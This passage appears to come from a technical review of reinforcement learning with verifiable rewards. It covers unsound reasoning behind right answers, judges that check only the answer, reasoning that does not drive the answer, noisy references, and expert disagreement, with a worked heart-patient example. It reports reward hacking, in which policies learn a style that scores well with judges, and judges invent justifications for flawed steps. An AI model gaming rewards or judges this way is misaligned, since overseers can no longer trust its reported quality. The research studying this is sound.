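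Mang and colleagues then trained the same base model with a reward for the quality of the whole solution. For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote criteria that any valid method could satisfy, and a small model learned to score solutions against them. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one sound solution rose from 26.7% under the answer reward to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the model wrote out more steps. *PRIME* (2026) reports a similar benefit from requiring a consistent derivation as well as the right answer. Average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The paper attributes the difference to lucky guesses under the answer reward.

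These results conflict less with those of Wen and colleagues than they seem to. Sound reasoning can become more common during training, as Wen and colleagues found, even if a good deal of reasoning is still unsound afterwards, as Mang and colleagues found.

### Judges that start from the answer

Nearly all of these figures depend on a language model's judgment of the reasoning. Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for their larger counts. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human experts, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.90. The researchers found no sign that Gemini favoured the model trained on its criteria.

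*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) suggests that such judges tend to be too lenient. The researchers gave reasoning models mathematical solutions with trivial flaws but valid answers. The models often worked out the answer themselves and checked whether it matched, without carefully verifying the steps. Some noticed an odd step and made up a justification for it. When the researchers altered the models' internal representation of the final answer, the models often reversed their verdicts on the reasoning. If the judges in the other studies behaved this way, they missed some flawed solutions, and the true rates are higher than reported.

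The same leniency would weaken a reward based on a judge's view of the reasoning. Such a reward can also teach a model to write in a style that scores well. Gupta and Joshi report that rephrasing the responses of one policy trained on step-by-step scores removed 43% of its gain in reward.

Chen, He and Zhao provide some evidence on when reasoning improves. They studied problems that a model solved less than 10% of the time before training. Some became easy with training, but between 17% and 30% of them, depending on the model, stayed below 10% even though the model had sometimes found the right answer and earned a reward. They had GPT-5-mini rate the reasoning behind right answers from 0 to 5. The ratings improved substantially on the problems that the model learned, but started lower and mostly stayed low on the others.

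Giving the model more correct attempts at the problems it couldn't learn didn't help. The theorem could explain this, because if none of the traces are sound, $p_c$ is zero and the reward has no sound reasoning to reinforce. With much longer training, the reward on some of these problems suddenly jumped while accuracy on validation problems fell, which looks like memorisation. For arithmetic, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes what the model outputs but not how it represents reasoning errors internally.

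### Answers that don't depend on the reasoning

A trace can also be irrelevant to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure this by cutting the trace off after each token and making the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability of its final answer after the first $k$ tokens, and $p_{|z|}$ the probability after the full trace. The *causal importance* of the reasoning is

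$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{k=1}^{|z|} \text{JS}(p_k, p_{|z|})$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. A score near zero means the model had in effect chosen its answer before it began to reason.

A second measure, *sufficiency*, tests whether a reader could follow the trace. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and have GPT-4o-mini infer it twice, once with the question and once from the trace alone. The trace is sufficient if the two answers agree. The test is lenient, since a trace can pass with steps missing.

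When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 kinds of puzzle with an answer reward, the causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 of them and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Where both ended up low, a model trained to answer directly, without reasoning, generally did as well or better. In those cases, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in Wen and colleagues' notation are equal, so an answer reward reinforces good and bad reasoning equally.

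A model can solve many of these puzzles without writing anything down, so the results may not apply to hard diagnoses. *RFEval* (2026) finds a similar disconnection between reasoning and answers in finished models. When the researchers interfered with the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, the position taken in the reasoning often changed but the final answer didn't. The paper suggests that answer rewards contribute to this, although the models differ in many other ways.

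Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found two remedies. One was to fine-tune the model on a small set of good reasoning traces first. The other was to add causal importance and sufficiency to the reward. This improved both without lowering accuracy, and it required no expert reasoning.

### When the expert is wrong

The reference can be wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, are wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested how much such errors matter.

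Earlier work had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost less than 5 points on MATH-500 when trained on entirely wrong references. These references were supposed to be the model's own mistakes on DeepScaleR problems, but Zhu and Kang looked at 20 and found that eight were right. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the references with those lists using a program and a GPT-5 judge, and checked samples by hand. They removed the 16.4% of references that were correct. In some cases, the original checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. In others, the problem had several valid answers and the dataset listed only one.

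Wrong references did more damage with the 12,769 problems that remained. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 1.5 points lower than with clean data when 10% of the references were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. Rewarding the model merely for putting an answer in a box worked at least as well as using the wrong references. The model trained on wrong references also did worse than the untrained model when both had several attempts at each problem.

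In the experiment by Lv and colleagues described earlier, a policy learned well with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions. It probably avoided these losses because of which answers the errors rewarded. Suppose the reference for the heart patient wrongly says "pericarditis". Of eight attempts, four say pericarditis, two say heart attack and two say something else. The average reward is 0.5, so relative to that average the pericarditis attempts get +0.5 and the correct ones get −0.5. Random errors would reward different wrong answers at different times and partly cancel out, but the wrong reference rewards the same mistake every time, and the policy already tends to make it.

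Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. Their policy received about two and a half times as much reward on the wrong references as on the right ones, because it could easily reproduce its own mistakes. Its responses also became shorter and less varied.

An implausible reference should do less harm. If the reference were "gout", all eight attempts would earn 0 and the policy would learn nothing. Gupta and Joshi describe a related effect when a policy is trained on the majority answer from its own attempts. At the start of training, 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong attempts didn't match the wrong majority answer and so correctly earned 0.

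Yet random references did the most damage. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as references, the policy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. This may be because GRPO magnifies rare accidental matches. If one of 16 attempts happens to match, its advantage is 3.9, so training strongly reinforces the nonsensical reasoning that produced it. Random errors are therefore not always less harmful than other errors, and that pattern holds only when the random errors are in the reward.

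Five improved training algorithms barely helped when half of the references were wrong. One was Cai, Wang and colleagues' forward correction, which Zhu and Kang supplied with the true error rate. The method assumes that errors don't depend on the question, but these errors did.

Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs everyday questions with database queries, and found errors in 372 of them (62%). They corrected the errors and trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original version than with the corrected one.

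All these experiments used a program to compare answers. A likelihood reward would probably also teach the policy the wrong reference, but the details depend on the formula. VeriFree weights its answer term by probability, so it would almost ignore a wrong reference of "gout" but reinforce one of "pericarditis". The simple versions of JEPO and LaTRO would train the policy to write either one, even after a sound argument for a heart attack.

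### When competent experts disagree

In the BIRD corrections, the person proposing a change and the person checking it disagreed only twice, so most of the errors were clear mistakes. But in law, medicine and policy, two competent experts can read the same case and reach different conclusions, and a dataset with one reference per question records only one of them. How often this happens in the training sets for these methods is an open question. Zhu and Kang provide the nearest figure. Even in mathematics, GPT-5 Pro found the reference incomplete for 9.0% of the problems.

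Suppose a frail 85-year-old has had a small heart attack and ten cardiologists read her notes. Six would examine her arteries with a catheter and open any blockage. Four would treat her with drugs alone. A policy attempts the case eight times, recommending the catheter three times, drugs three times and sending her home twice, which none of the cardiologists would do. The table compares three rewards, with advantages in brackets.

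| Recommendation | Match with one expert, who chose the catheter | Match with any expert | Share of experts who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catheter | 1 (+0.63) | 1 (+0.25) | 0.6 (+0.23) |
| Drugs | 0 (−0.38) | 1 (+0.25) | 0.4 (+0.03) |
| Send home | 0 (−0.38) | 0 (−0.75) | 0 (−0.38) |

With a single reference, the policy learns to avoid the drug treatment as strongly as it avoids sending the patient home. Accepting any expert's answer fixes this, but one careless expert can then make a bad answer acceptable. Rewarding each answer by the share of experts who agree with it is less sensitive to a single mistake. It still favours the majority's answer, so once no attempt sends the patient home, the drug treatment gets a negative advantage.

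The partial credit in medical projects such as MedUPS and CURE-Med doesn't solve this problem, because it measures how close an answer comes to a single reference. ConRub-Med keeps only the criteria that three language models all support, so it tends to leave disputed points out of the reward. The other two rewards in the table need several expert opinions per question, which would multiply the cost of the data.

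If the training set contains many similar patients, each with one cardiologist's opinion, the choice of likelihood score matters. Let $q$ be the probability that the policy gives to the catheter, with the rest on drugs. The average reward is then

$$\text{product: } 0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q), \qquad \text{log: } 0.6 \log q + 0.4 \log(1-q)$$

The product is highest when $q$ is 1, so VeriFree, like a verifier, would train the policy to recommend the catheter every time. The log is highest when $q$ is 0.6, which matches the split among the experts. Training on the log spreads probability over several answers, which lowers accuracy on mathematics problems but is an advantage here.

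But a model that recommends drugs to four in ten similar patients at random isn't much use to a doctor either. The most helpful answer might be that both treatments are defensible, with the reasons for each. That answer doesn't match either expert's conclusion, and Su and colleagues prompt the verifier to reject ambiguous answers. The verifier could reward it only if the reference recorded the experts' disagreement.
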